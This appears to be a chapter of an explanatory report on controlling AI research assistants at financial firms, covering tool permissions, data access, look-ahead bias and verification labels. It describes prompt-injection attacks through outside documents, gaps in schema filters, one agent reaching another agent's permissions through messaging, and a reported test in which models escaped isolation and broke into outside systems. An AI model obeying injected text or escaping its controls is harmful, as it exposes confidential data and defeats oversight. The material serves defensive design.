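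These limits don't determine what an agent will do within them. Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that helped staff respond to technical failures. It could read system logs, post in the company's Slack and draft documents. In November 2025, Anthropic moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During a later incident, the agent found the cause before any engineer arrived, then messaged another agent that had access to the code. The second agent wrote a fix, which an engineer reviewed before it went live.

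One agent had no permission to change code, but it could message another agent that did. A research firm can create the same gap if it withholds the trading tool from an assistant but lets the assistant post in a channel where a trading agent takes requests. Checking each agent's permissions separately would miss this, so the firm also has to check which agents can contact one another.

### Prompt injection

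*Prompt injection* is text in a document or web page that the model treats as an instruction even though its user didn't give it. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stretch of text, with nothing that reliably separates the two. An attacker without access to the firm's systems can do this by putting text in something the assistant will read.

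Research assistants are exposed to attack because they mostly read other people's documents. Clinton treats anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter as untrusted, including outside email, the open web and third-party documents. Official filings are harder to tamper with than web pages, but the company that wrote a filing has an interest in how investors' software summarises it.

Newer models resist injection better, and Clinton writes that attack success rates keep falling but have not reached zero. He gives no figures. A defender should therefore assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what they can do. Clinton's team asks four questions about each proposed agent: what untrusted content it reads, what it can do and under whose identity, how much damage it could cause, and whether the firm could see it happening.

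If an assistant can read earnings-call transcripts and save drafts, but can't open confidential files or contact anyone, a successful prompt injection could put a false sentence into a draft, which whoever checks the draft would need to catch. If the same assistant also had the firm's unpublished research and an email tool, the injection could make it send that research to an outsider.

Some defences are only instructions to the model. The FinVeriQA prototype labels news articles as untrusted text before passing them to a model, which helps only if the model responds to the label as intended. The prototype's tools for outside agents are all read-only, and that limit holds however the model responds.

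### Separate roles in Anthropic's finance templates

An assistant that can read outside documents, query internal systems and write files has all the abilities an attacker needs. Anthropic's finance templates split these abilities among several *subagents*, additional models that the main agent calls for specific tasks.

The clearest description is in Anthropic's README for its *GL Reconciler* template. The template compares a firm's general ledger (its main accounts) with the subledger (the detailed records behind them) and reports mismatches, called *breaks*. To do so, it reads statements from trading partners and from custodians, the institutions that hold a firm's assets. Outsiders write these statements, so they could contain injected instructions. The README assigns the abilities as follows.

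| Role | Reads outside documents? | What it can do with files | Connectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Yes | Open and search | None |
| Orchestrator | No | Open, search and find; it can also start other roles | Read-only access to the two ledgers |
| Resolver (the writer) | No | Open, create and edit | None |

The reader opens a custodian's statement and returns the relevant entries in a fixed format. The orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others, receives those entries and can look up the matching ledger records. The critic then rechecks each break against trusted sources. The resolver writes the report only after this check and saves it in an output folder for the firm's controller to approve.

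An instruction hidden in a statement can do little even if it takes over the reader, because the reader cannot run commands, change files or query the ledgers. The resolver can write files, but it never receives the statement. No role can post an entry to the ledgers, and Anthropic leaves any adjustment to a person working outside the agent.

According to *Architecture*, part of a third-party walkthrough of the repository, exactly one subagent in each template has the write tool. *Design Patterns & Notable Decisions*, from the same walkthrough, adds that subagents cannot start their own subagents. An automated test rejects any configuration that would let them, so anyone auditing the permissions has only one layer to examine.

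According to the *Earnings Reviewer Cookbook*, the Earnings Reviewer uses a transcript reader to extract management's forecasts and main themes, a model updater with read-only connectors to enter the forecasts in the analyst's spreadsheet, and a note writer to draft the note. The guide describes the note writer as the only role with permission to write, but it also gives the model updater a sandboxed command line and says that the updater returns a changed spreadsheet. A program with a command line can usually create and alter files, so a firm should check what the sandbox permits as well as which roles have the write tool.

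The guide lists no critic for this template. Instead, the model updater compares management's forecasts with outside analysts' average forecast. This comparison can reveal an implausible number, but it cannot confirm what management said on the call.

The templates also contain instructions that duplicate the software limits. The system prompt for the Earnings Reviewer includes an instruction not to publish its draft spreadsheet and note. Its listed configuration has no publishing tool, so the instruction is a second safeguard. If a firm later adds a tool that can send files, the instruction will be the only safeguard.

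### What can pass between the roles

Text from an outside document reaches the other roles only through the reader's output, so the templates restrict that output. The reader has to return its findings in JSON, a text format with named fields, and a *schema* specifies what each field may contain. Software rejects any output that does not match the schema.

*Design Patterns & Notable Decisions* reproduces part of the schema for the GL Reconciler. An account name may have at most 64 characters, which must be letters, digits or one of four punctuation marks, with no spaces. References to evidence may have at most 256 characters and may also contain spaces, slashes and number signs, but neither field could hold a paragraph of hidden instructions.

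The filter's limits make a successful injection harder but don't rule it out, because a field with room for 256 letters, spaces and full stops can hold a short English sentence. The walkthrough's conclusion that an injected instruction in English cannot survive the filter is therefore too strong. A firm could remove much of the remaining risk by accepting only references that match documents it already holds.

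The filter also works only if the firm runs the separate program that checks the reader's output against the schema. According to the walkthrough, Anthropic's servers do not enforce the schema. The script that sets up the agents removes it before sending the configuration. If a firm installs the template without the checking program, nothing limits what the reader passes on.

Requests from one template to another are less well protected. The GL Reconciler can pass verified breaks to a template that closes the month's books. To do this, the orchestrator writes a request in its ordinary text, and a script finds and forwards it. The developers acknowledge in the script's comments that a document could contain text resembling such a request, and that the script might forward it if the orchestrator repeated it. To reduce this risk, the script accepts only known templates as recipients and checks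 the request's format. For real use, the developers recommend a dedicated tool call, which a model cannot produce just by quoting a document.

Format rules can't detect a false number that is formatted correctly. If a statement gives a balance of 1,520,000 instead of the correct 1,250,000, the wrong number still has the right length and contains only permitted characters. The GL Reconciler can catch the error because the critic can compare the balance with the firm's own ledger. A research assistant that takes a revenue figure from a doctored web page can catch the error only if something checks the figure against the filing.

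Rajpurohit and colleagues tested how much the results of a check depend on which passage the answers are compared with. They took 60 questions about company filings, each with a passage containing the answer, and raised or lowered the key figure in the passage by 18% or 27%. Mistral-7B answered from the altered passages. One check accepted an answer if its figure appeared in the altered passage, and it flagged 35% of the answers. Another check used the original passage and flagged 77%.

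The 35% overstates how well the weaker check detects false evidence, because answers that copied the altered figure always passed and only answers with some other number were flagged. The researchers had the correct passage ready, whereas a firm would first have to find it, so the 77% is a best case. Mistral-7B was also right only half the time with unaltered passages, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to stronger models. The two results differ because a check that relies on the same false figure as the answer cannot reveal that the figure is false, whichever model is used.

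The prototype made a similar error without any attack. When asked how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter, it reported AMD figures from a built-in sample file as NVIDIA's. The code accepted the answer because the numbers matched the Python results exactly, but it did not check which company they belonged to.

### US banks tighten controls on their own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped controls meant to isolate them from the internet during a cybersecurity test and broke into outside systems, including some belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported on 23 November that several large and mid-sized US banks had responded by restricting their own AI agents. The report names none of these banks and relies almost entirely on unnamed sources. The full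 text in Hindustan Times gives the number of sources behind each measure.

| Measure | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| Limiting what internal agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems | Four |
| Reviewing ways to disconnect a faulty agent, and studying how to detect one that uses an employee's credentials | Four |
| Restricting agents' credentials and activities, and isolating test systems from daily operations | Two |
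| Limiting how long agents can work, and keeping passwords and records out of their reach | One |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do | One |
| Recording which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved | One |
| Testing backup processes for work such as loan processing and fraud detection | One |

The measures closely match the controls described above. Three sources said that some of the access controls already existed and that banks had since tested, reinforced or extended them. One source concluded that written instructions alone may not prevent an agent from taking unwanted actions. The report does not say how many banks adopted each measure, or whether any measure applies to research assistants.

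The July incident is also an imperfect guide to the risk from such an assistant. OpenAI said it had tested the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and the test was about breaking into systems. According to the sources, no bank has suffered a similar incident. Still, the July incident gives banks a reason to test whether their isolation works.

Naresh Raheja, a risk consultant and former official at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, was one of the few people to speak on the record. He said banks were putting more emphasis on monitoring agents after deployment, because agents can behave in ways that did not appear in testing. For example, Anthropic's incident-response agent showed new behaviour only after a change of model.

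### What withholding tools costs

Tight limits have drawbacks, and one source told Reuters that the Hugging Face incident had made banks more reluctant to adopt the latest models. Rajpurohit and colleagues measured some of the drawbacks of removing individual tools by making models work without a calculator or a price feed.

The researchers tested a Python program and Mistral-7B on 100 financial calculations, such as growth rates, margins and earnings per share. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 0.1 or 1% of the exact value. The Python program got all 100 right, and Mistral-7B got 29. The model answered every question, but got every quarterly growth, annual growth and gross margin calculation wrong. Many of its wrong answers looked plausible. In one case it reported a 9.44% decline as 6.83% growth, an error that could reverse the conclusion of a research note.

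The researchers asked Mistral-7B for the current share prices of ten large companies. Without a price feed, its answers were wrong by 210% on average, and none came within 5% of the market price. Two stocks account for most of that average. The model priced Amazon at $3,400 when it traded at about $254, and Alphabet at $1,630 when it traded at about $323. Both answers match prices from before the companies split their shares. For the other eight stocks, the average error was about 57%, still far too large for any valuation. When the researchers gave the model the live prices, it repeated all ten correctly.

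The arithmetic result does not carry over to the strongest models of 2026. Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023, and the researchers asked it to reply with only a number, which left it little room to work through the steps. On the same problems, the newer Ministral 3 8B got 72% right. OpenAI's gpt-5, set to minimal reasoning, got 49 of the first 50 right. The researchers did not test any newer models, but those such as GPT-6 Astra would very likely do at least as well. A firm that runs a small model on its own computers to keep data in-house may still face a gap closer to Mistral-7B's.

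A calculator is useful even at the best of these scores, one error in 50. That sample is too small to measure the error rate precisely, and the true rate could be as high as about 10%. Even at 2%, a note with 20 independent calculations would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰). A calculator costs almost nothing to run and removes that risk if the model gives it the right inputs.

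Newer models still need a price feed, because reasoning can't reveal a price that changed this morning. The size of the error will probably differ, since a newer model may have learned more recent prices or may respond that it has no current data.

Tools also introduce errors. In the prototype, the search tool placed a correct passage among its top five results for only 76% of 50 questions about filings. When the live price tool cannot get a quote, it returns an error instead of substituting sample data, which is a safer way to fail. Its prices expire after 60 seconds, so the assistant cannot reuse an old price as current.

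These drawbacks are a reason to allow some tools freely and restrict others. A calculator cannot contact anyone or change a record, and a read-only price feed gives the assistant little extra authority, so withholding them causes errors and adds almost no safety. If the assistant only needs arithmetic, a firm should give it a simple calculator rather than a full command line. Email and trading tools save an analyst perhaps a minute per note, and an error with either is much harder to undo.

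Banning the assistant altogether can also backfire. Clinton warns that employees then connect their own agents, which the firm cannot monitor and usually cannot switch off. Anthropic sells agents, so he has an interest in making that argument, but none of the controls in this section apply to an analyst who pastes a filing into an unapproved chatbot.

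## Limiting the data the assistant can see

Even a read-only file search, which cannot send an email or place an order, can show an analyst a memo about an unannounced takeover. Firms limit what an assistant can read for four reasons: some sources are unreliable, some are confidential, some contain information from after the date under study, and some are subject to contracts or privacy duties. A source can be safe in one respect and not in another. The takeover memo may be accurate but is still confidential, and a public web page may show last week's share price, which is too recent for a study of an earlier date.

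### A fixed bundle, an approved list or the open web

The strictest limit is to give the assistant only a set of supplied sources, as Luo and colleagues did for each system in their memo study. A looser limit is a list of approved data providers, and the least restrictive option is access to the open web.

If every claim in a note has to come from a bundle of five documents, a person or a program can search all five and identify any claim they don't support. If the assistant can use the open web, a checker who finds no support for a claim can't tell whether the model invented it or took it from a page that has since changed.

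An approved provider also makes it easier to find the right number. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked several AI systems 500 questions about single figures in company accounts, first with web search alone and then with added access to a financial database. With extended reasoning on, database access raised accuracy from 69.2% to 90.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 70.8% to 89.2% for GPT-5.2, and from 19.8% to 90.8% for Claude Opus 4.5.

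The test favours the database. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, which sells it, and they drew the questions from it, so it always contained the answers. Claude's web search also returned only short snippets, while the other two systems could open whole pages and PDFs, and Claude often gave no answer. The gap of about 20 points for the other two is a better estimate of the database's benefit, though it is probably still too high.

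Newer models also make mistakes when they use the open web. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on questions about current market data and company figures. The models had only web tools, and the correct answers came from a professional data service. Scores ranged from 70.9% to 76.7%.

Models that failed usually searched enough but took a number that didn't quite match the question. Some took the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds from an aggregator (1.247%) instead of the official curve (1.2439%). For a thinly traded Hong Kong share, models treated a day without trades as the latest trading session. Wang and colleagues had dropped question types that every model in a trial run got right, so models would probably do better on routine lookups. They did not test the models with the professional service, so the study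 doesn't measure how much it would have helped.

The first drawback of a narrow bundle is missing context. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of analysts' queries, traces each grading criterion to the kind of source that supplies the answer. SEC filings supply the answers for 59% of the criteria on extracting financial data, but only 39% of all criteria. For questions about earnings and company events, 68% of the criteria rely on material such as call transcripts and press releases. An assistant that reads only filings can therefore fill in a table of results but will struggle to explain what management said about them.

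The second drawback is stale data. Wang and colleagues followed 109 of their questions over three days in September 2026, and the correct answer changed at least once for 76 of them (70%). An answer copied from the previous day was wrong for about three in five questions. Most of the changes were in share prices and trading data, while policy interest rates hardly changed. A revenue figure in a 10-Q stays the same unless the company restates it. A firm can therefore freeze the filings in a bundle and use a live feed for prices, as Rajpurohit and colleagues did.

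The third is a false "not disclosed". Codex made this error in the memo study even though it had the figure. A missing document can also cause it. If a company gives a figure only in its earnings release and the bundle leaves the release out, an assistant can search every document it has and still be wrong to write that the company did not disclose the figure. It is safer to tell the assistant to write "not found in the documents supplied" and to list those documents, so that the reader can see what is missing.

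Results in *Investor's Last Exam* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a firm can close off the open web without much loss of quality if it offers a broad enough library of approved documents. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1 out of 100 on equity research assignments with a controlled database and 68.3 on the same assignments with the public web. The database holds 3.43 million document versions, including filings, earnings calls, analyst estimates and news, so the result is little evidence of how well an assistant would work from a bundle of five documents.

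Such a library also needs rules about which source to prefer. Luo and colleagues' prompt put SEC filings first, followed by earnings releases, presentations and call transcripts. For *FinFIRST* (2026), a financial search benchmark, experts mapped 138 sources and recorded each one's authority level and the companies and measures it suits. A separate benchmark also called *FrontierFinance* (2026) gives full marks for sourcing only if every reference comes from a permitted source and states the document type and fiscal period. A firm could hold its own drafts to the same standard.

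### Deal files and research

*Material non-public information* is undisclosed information that would affect a security's price, and the law restricts trading on it. An investment bank receives such information whenever a company hires it to arrange a merger or sell shares. The bank's traders and research analysts work on the public side of the market and should not see this information. Banks therefore keep *information barriers* between them and the staff who work on deals, using separate folders and systems, and rules about who may talk to whom.

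Shen (2025), who works in the industry, offers a thought experiment in *GenAI on Wall Street* in which an assistant breaches such a barrier. A trader asks the bank's internal assistant to summarise the bank's recent activity in a listed stock. The assistant gives the average trading volume, then adds that the merger team expects to sign a deal for the company next week. The breach occurs even though the trader did nothing improper and the model did what it was asked.

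A *shared index* can expose documents to people who aren't allowed to open them. To make a firm's documents searchable, software splits them into passages and stores these in one place. When someone asks a question, the software finds the closest matches and puts them in the model's prompt. If it built the index with an administrator's access and didn't record who could open each original, anyone who searches for a company's name can get passages from a confidential memo about its merger.

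A *broad connector* has the same effect without an index. If it logs in to the document store with one powerful account for all users, the store can't distinguish a trader's request from a banker's. *Memory*, the notes some assistants keep between sessions, is a third route. A banker's assistant might save a note that a retailer is for sale, and a colleague in research who shares that memory could receive it weeks later.

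The main remedy is to give the assistant exactly the same access as the person using it. When an analyst signs in, the connector passes their identity to the document store, which returns only files the analyst could open directly. If the documents are indexed for search, each passage keeps the access list of its original document, and the search removes passages the analyst isn't allowed to see before sending any to the model. Filtering at this stage is important because once a restricted merger memo is in the prompt, only an instruction to the model keeps it out of the answer.

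User permissions don't fully control copies of information. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) reproduces a control from the US standards agency NIST that separates who may access information from where it may travel. For example, a banker who is allowed to read a deal memo may ask the assistant to summarize it. If the assistant saves the summary in a folder open to the whole bank, an analyst with valid permissions for that folder can read it, even without access to the memo. Summaries, memory notes and index entries need to inherit the restrictions of the documents they came from.

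Where a bank already has strict barriers between divisions, Shen recommends a separate version of the assistant for each. The research and merger teams then share no index or memory that could leak information between them. However, the bank has to run several systems and still needs a way to give research the material it may use. Shen would also require new approval before a bank extends an assistant to another group of users, since that group may not be allowed to see all the data sources approved for the first.

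Even if the assistant can open only the files its user can open, the firm's existing permissions still have to be correct. A deal folder left open to all staff years ago may have caused no trouble because nobody knew where it was. A search assistant can find it in seconds, so a firm should check for such folders before it connects the document store. The assistant should also respond with a plain "no results" when a user lacks access to the matching documents. If it tells an analyst that it has documents on a retailer but cannot show them, it reveals that the bank may be working on a deal.

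### Information from after the date under study

Before a fund trusts an assistant's recommendations, it may run a *backtest*, in which the assistant makes decisions for past dates and the fund compares them with what the market did next. The test is valid only if the assistant works with what investors knew at the time. If it uses later facts, the results have *look-ahead bias* and appear better than anyone could have achieved.

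*Point-in-time data* records what was available on each date. Suppose a company reports revenue of $500 million in February and corrects it to $480 million in June. An ordinary database may keep only the corrected figure, so a backtest for March would use a number that nobody had until June. A point-in-time database keeps both figures and the date on which each became public.

A web search limited by date can still return later information. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tasks about Tesla, GPT-6 Astra searched for pages from before 24 March 2026 and received one dated 2 July, which reported the deliveries the model was supposed to forecast. Some pages also keep their original date after an update. Sources from after the cutoff appeared in 57% of the public-web runs. Average scores were almost the same with the public web as with the controlled database, so a firm could not have detected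 the leak from the scores.

Jiang and colleagues' database records when each version of a document became available. Searches, downloads and stored results all apply the same cutoff, and the agent runs calculations in a workspace with no network access. A later check can provide a second safeguard. For example, the verification system in *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks that each cited document was public by the chosen date.

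None of these controls removes what the model learned in training. The training data of a model trained on text up to the end of 2023 includes accounts of the 2020 market crash and recovery. When judging a headline from 2020, the model may recall how the share price moved afterwards. Such recall probably also explains why some memos in Luo and colleagues' study mentioned events from after the quarter, although the instructions limited the models to the bundle.

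Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured this recall in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta whose training data ends in December 2023. They gave the model a company's name, its ticker and a date, with no news at all, and asked whether the share had gone up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". Their measure, *lookahead propensity* (LAP), adds the probabilities the model assigned to the two definite answers:

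LAP = P(up) + P(down).

LAP is near 1 when the model gives a definite answer and near 0 when it doesn't. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Kodak had announced a large government loan the day before, and its shares rose by roughly 318%. The average LAP was about 0.88 for 2020. It never exceeded 0.0001 in 7,806 queries about 2024, which is after the training data ends.

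The researchers then tested whether this recall affects forecasts. They had the model rate 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price, and estimated

next-day return = β₁ × rating + β₂ × LAP + β₃ × (rating × LAP) + error.

If the ratings came only from reasoning about the headline, β₃ should be zero under the researchers' assumptions. A positive β₃ means the ratings predict returns better on the days the model remembers. Overall, a rating one step higher was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. An increase of one standard deviation in LAP raised that difference by 0.067 percentage points, or about 32%. When the model forecast companies' capital spending from earnings calls, the corresponding increase was about 12%.

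Gao and colleagues designed the test to detect contamination, not to measure its size, so the 32% is not the share of the model's skill that is false. The days a model remembers also have heavy news coverage, and headlines may simply be more informative on those days. The test found no effect in 2024, as the researchers expected, but LAP was so close to zero that year that the test could hardly have detected one. The stronger evidence is that the model's recalled direction predicted returns without any headline, so the model had evidently stored some of the outcomes.

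Hiding company names or telling the model to ignore later events doesn't reliably stop it from recalling past values, according to earlier experiments cited by Gao and colleagues. A firm can restrict the backtest to dates after the model's training data ends, but that period is short and starts over with each new model.

The alternative is a point-in-time model, which is trained only on text from before a given date. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduces twelve, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 70 billion for the Llama model. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that such models remain much smaller and weaker than the leading open ones. They are more useful for checking a backtest than for writing research. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) compared standard open models with point-in-time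 models in different market periods and found that the standard models' apparent investment skill declined in a way that indicated look-ahead bias.

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 AI trading systems and found reports of time-based data splits for only 50. The others may have used such splits without reporting them, but a fund should ask a vendor how it split its data before believing its backtest. Look-ahead bias is not a concern for a note on the quarter that has just ended. The model is more likely to use an old fact from its training data instead of the new one in the filing.

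### Licences, client data and what the provider keeps

A firm may subscribe to a source and still have no right to give it to an assistant. If an analyst uploads another broker's research report, the model provider may store a copy on its servers, the firm may keep a second copy in a search index, and the analyst's finished note may pass parts of the report on to clients. A licence that lets the analyst read the report doesn't necessarily allow any of these uses. The firm has to check whether the contract covers processing by AI, storage outside the vendor's system, use by colleagues without a subscription, and quotation in published work.

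These limits can also make the assistant's work harder to check. The data service behind *LiveSearch* is proprietary, so outside researchers cannot freely rerun the questions against it. Wang and colleagues instead offer dated copies of the answers and controlled access for evaluation. A research firm has a similar problem if its assistant takes a figure from a licensed database that the reviewer cannot open.

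An assistant that drafts notes on company results does not need client data, so the simplest control is not to give it access to any. In the United States, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial institutions to tell customers what information they collect and share, and to let customers opt out of some kinds of sharing. According to *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025), a study of US banks' privacy policies, the act covers only "nonpublic personal information" connected with financial products or services, such as a customer's name, income or social security number. A pension fund's share holdings are not personal information in this sense, but the bank may have promised in a contract to keep them confidential.

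An analyst's questions can also be sensitive. If a fund's analysts ask about the same small company thirty times in a week, someone who reads their prompts could guess what the fund is about to buy. A firm therefore needs to know what the model provider keeps, which may include prompts, answers, uploaded files and memory notes. The contract should state how long the provider keeps each, whether its staff can read them, whether it may train models on them, and how the firm can have them deleted. Terms differ between products, and an employee's personal account may not have the protections the firm negotiated. Shen adds that if a firm's own system saves prompts to improve the assistant, the firm should ask whether it has told users and whether they can refuse.

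### Permissions for an equity analyst's assistant

Suppose an analyst at a bank covers US retailers and uses an assistant to draft notes on their quarterly results. The bank also advises companies on mergers. The assistant reads all its sources under the analyst's identity and cannot change them.

| Source | May the assistant read it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| SEC filings of the companies covered | Yes | They are public and formal, and anyone can check a claim against them. The system should keep every version with its filing date. |
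| Earnings releases, presentations and call transcripts | Yes | They contain context and adjusted figures that filings may lack. Filings take priority for GAAP figures. |
| Licensed price and company data | Yes, if the licence covers AI use | Prices go out of date within a day. Each figure needs a time and a definition. |
| Other brokers' research | Only where the licence allows it | Uploading or quoting a report may breach the contract. |
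| News and the open web | Approved sites only | Other pages may be outdated or contain hidden instructions. A figure found here needs confirmation from a primary source. |
| The analyst's own spreadsheets and notes | Yes | The task needs them, and the analyst already has access. |
| Colleagues' unpublished research | Only if the analyst is on the same project | An unpublished change of recommendation could move a share price. |
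| Merger and share-sale files | No | They contain material non-public information. |
| Firm-wide email and chat | No | They mix both sides of the barrier, and a single search could return a deal discussion. |
| Client holdings, orders and personal details | No | A note on company results does not need them. |
| Memory from earlier sessions | The analyst's own research sessions only | Shared notes could carry information between teams. |

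A backtest needs a separate setup that replaces the live sources with a point-in-time archive and covers only dates after the model's training data ends.

The assistant's permissions also have to change when the analyst's role does. If the bank brings the analyst into a confidential deal, the assistant would gain access to the deal files too. The bank should provide a separate workspace for the deal, with its own memory, so that no deal information can turn up in the analyst's next research note.

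## Marking outputs as unverified

An assistant with well-chosen tools and documents still misreads some filings, and its wrong figures look just like its right ones. Labels let readers see which statements somebody has checked. Firms can label the product, each document or each claim.

### Three levels of label

A *general disclaimer* is a fixed sentence in the product, such as a line under the chat window warning that the assistant can make mistakes. Because it applies equally to every answer, it doesn't help an analyst decide which figures to check first. It is useful mainly to new users, who may not know that the assistant makes errors.

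A *document status* describes one draft. If a note has "AI draft, unverified" at the top, a portfolio manager can decline to trade on it and ask the analyst to check it first. The manager still doesn't know which of the note's fifty claims need attention. Similarly, if a note is marked "checked", the analyst may have checked only the table of results.

A *claim status* describes one statement, so a reader can go straight to the doubtful ones. Agentic FinSearch's *XBRL Validation Pipeline* describes such a system in a financial research assistant. XBRL is the machine-readable format in which companies tag the figures in their filings. When the user clicks a button under an answer, a program compares the answer's figures with the tagged ones and marks each as verified, mismatch, skipped or not applicable. It underlines mismatches in red and gives the size of the difference. It skips a claim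 it cannot evaluate and gives the reason, so the user knows to check it by hand. "Not applicable" is for ratios that a company's accounts don't support, such as the current ratio of a bank that doesn't report current assets separately.

Giving claims a status helps only if the system can check enough of them. Agentic FinSearch checks claims against only three filings, one each from Apple, Microsoft and Tesla for fiscal 2023, so it skips figures about any other company.

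The labels also need fixed definitions. If "unverified" means that a program reached no verdict, as in the memo study by Luo and colleagues, the analyst should search further. If it means that nobody has run the check yet, the analyst should run it first.

### The four statuses of a claim

A firm could track each claim through four statuses.

| Status | What it means | What moves a claim up to it | What sends it back |
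|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing and nobody independent of the model has confirmed the claim against evidence | Every new claim starts here | – |
| Machine-checked | A program found matching evidence in a named source | Company, measure, period, unit and value all match | An edit to the sentence, or a newer version of the source |
| Checked by a named person | Someone opened the source and confirmed the claim in context | The person records their name, the date and the page they read | The same events, or a credible report of an error |
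| Approved | Someone with authority accepted the whole note for a stated use | Every factual claim has the status the firm requires for that use | Any change to a claim, or a new use, such as sending an internal note to clients |

Suppose the retail analyst's assistant writes, "Net sales in the second quarter were $4.82 billion," about a US retailer. The sentence starts as unverified, even if it links to the 10-Q. A program then finds the tagged net sales figure for the quarter, $4,817 million. Because this rounds to $4.82 billion, the program marks the sentence as machine-checked and records which filing it used.

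A program can also reject a claim or abstain, and either way the sentence stays unverified. If it had found $4,281 million instead, it would have rejected the claim and sent the sentence back to the analyst with both values. If it had found nothing, it would have abstained, and the sentence would have stayed unverified until a person looked for the evidence.

The analyst opens the 10-Q and sees that the figure covers the whole company and that the quarter had the usual 13 weeks. An extra week would have made a comparison with last year misleading, and checking only that the values matched would not have revealed it. The analyst confirms the sentence under their own name, and a supervisor reads the finished note and approves it for clients. The supervisor has to approve the note as a whole, because it can omit an important caveat even if every claim in it is correct. Opinions need a separate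 mark, because no filing can confirm them and analysts are legally required to separate them from facts.

Suppose a colleague changes "sales were" to "sales rose to" before publication. The figure is the same, but the sentence now also claims that sales were lower last year, which nobody has checked, so its status returns to unverified. Software can detect such edits if it stores a *hash*, a short code calculated from the exact text, with each status. Changing even one letter changes the hash. Correcting a typo would therefore also reset the status, so the program should rerun its own check automatically and show the reviewer only the words that changed.

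Two months later the company files an amended 10-Q with net sales of $4.79 billion. The check was correct for the earlier version, but the sentence is now out of date. Because the status includes the version of the filing, the software can find every claim that relied on the earlier one and mark it as unverified. It should do the same for figures calculated from net sales, such as the profit margin.

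All of this fails if someone pastes the sentence into a slide, because ordinary copying transfers the words without the record behind them. An unverified sentence then looks like any other line on the slide, and an approved one will still show $4.82 billion after the amendment.

A firm can reduce this risk by having the assistant write the status next to the number, as in "$4.82 billion (unverified)", so that the two are copied together. Someone can still delete the warning, but only deliberately. A link from the figure to its record would also let readers check the current status. The safest rule is to treat any figure without a status or a link as unverified.

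### Experiments on disclaimers and AI labels

There seems to be no published experiment in which professional analysts worked with drafts marked with verification statuses. Researchers have mostly tested simpler labels on members of the public.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a general disclaimer in an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it wrong, and answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

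The researchers looked at cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer, and compared how often people followed good and bad advice:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed.

Dividing the share of good advice people follow by the share of bad advice they follow gives a ratio of 1 when they cannot tell the two apart. On the logic questions, participants without the disclaimer followed 66% of the good advice and 56% of the bad, a ratio of 1.17. With the disclaimer, they followed 71% and 44%, a ratio of 1.62. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the bean estimates.

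This is modest support for disclaimers. The improvement on the logic questions was the only significant one among twelve comparisons of this ratio, so it may be due to chance. The participants' final answers were not significantly more accurate. Each person saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer over time, as they do with false alarms.

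*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) tested a financial disclaimer in a survey of 52 people and found that its position and prominence had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. Even those who saw no disclaimer reported an influence of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the most effective version. People evidently can't report this influence reliably, so the survey is weak evidence either way. One respondent said the AI disclaimer increased their confidence because the system seemed aware of its limits.

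Labels that identify AI as the author have small or inconsistent effects. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a public policy, labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or unlabelled. On average, the message raised support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that increase by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), although 94.6% of the people who saw the label believed it. The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show whether a label helps readers catch mistakes.

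By contrast, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of an article in a probability sample of UK adults, but had little other effect. Lower trust does not necessarily help, since a reader who trusts every AI draft a little less is no better at finding the wrong figure. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that a source label puts an item in a category but provides no evidence about the item itself.

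The experiment closest to finance is in Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha's *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026). The researchers asked 285 US adults to rate short pieces of personal finance advice on ten scales. They wrote each piece in the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner or an online forum, but kept the facts and recommendations the same. Some participants saw the correct source label, some a wrong one and some none.

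Correct labels significantly changed only one of the ten ratings, shifting the score for how well the advice suited the person's situation by 0.40 standard deviations. Wrong labels mattered more, with ratings for suitability and overall quality each rising by 0.42 standard deviations when AI-style advice appeared under another source's name. If verification labels work in a similar way, a false "checked by an analyst" label could do more harm than no label. This is a guess based on ratings by lay adults, who made no actual investments.

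### Showing the model's own uncertainty

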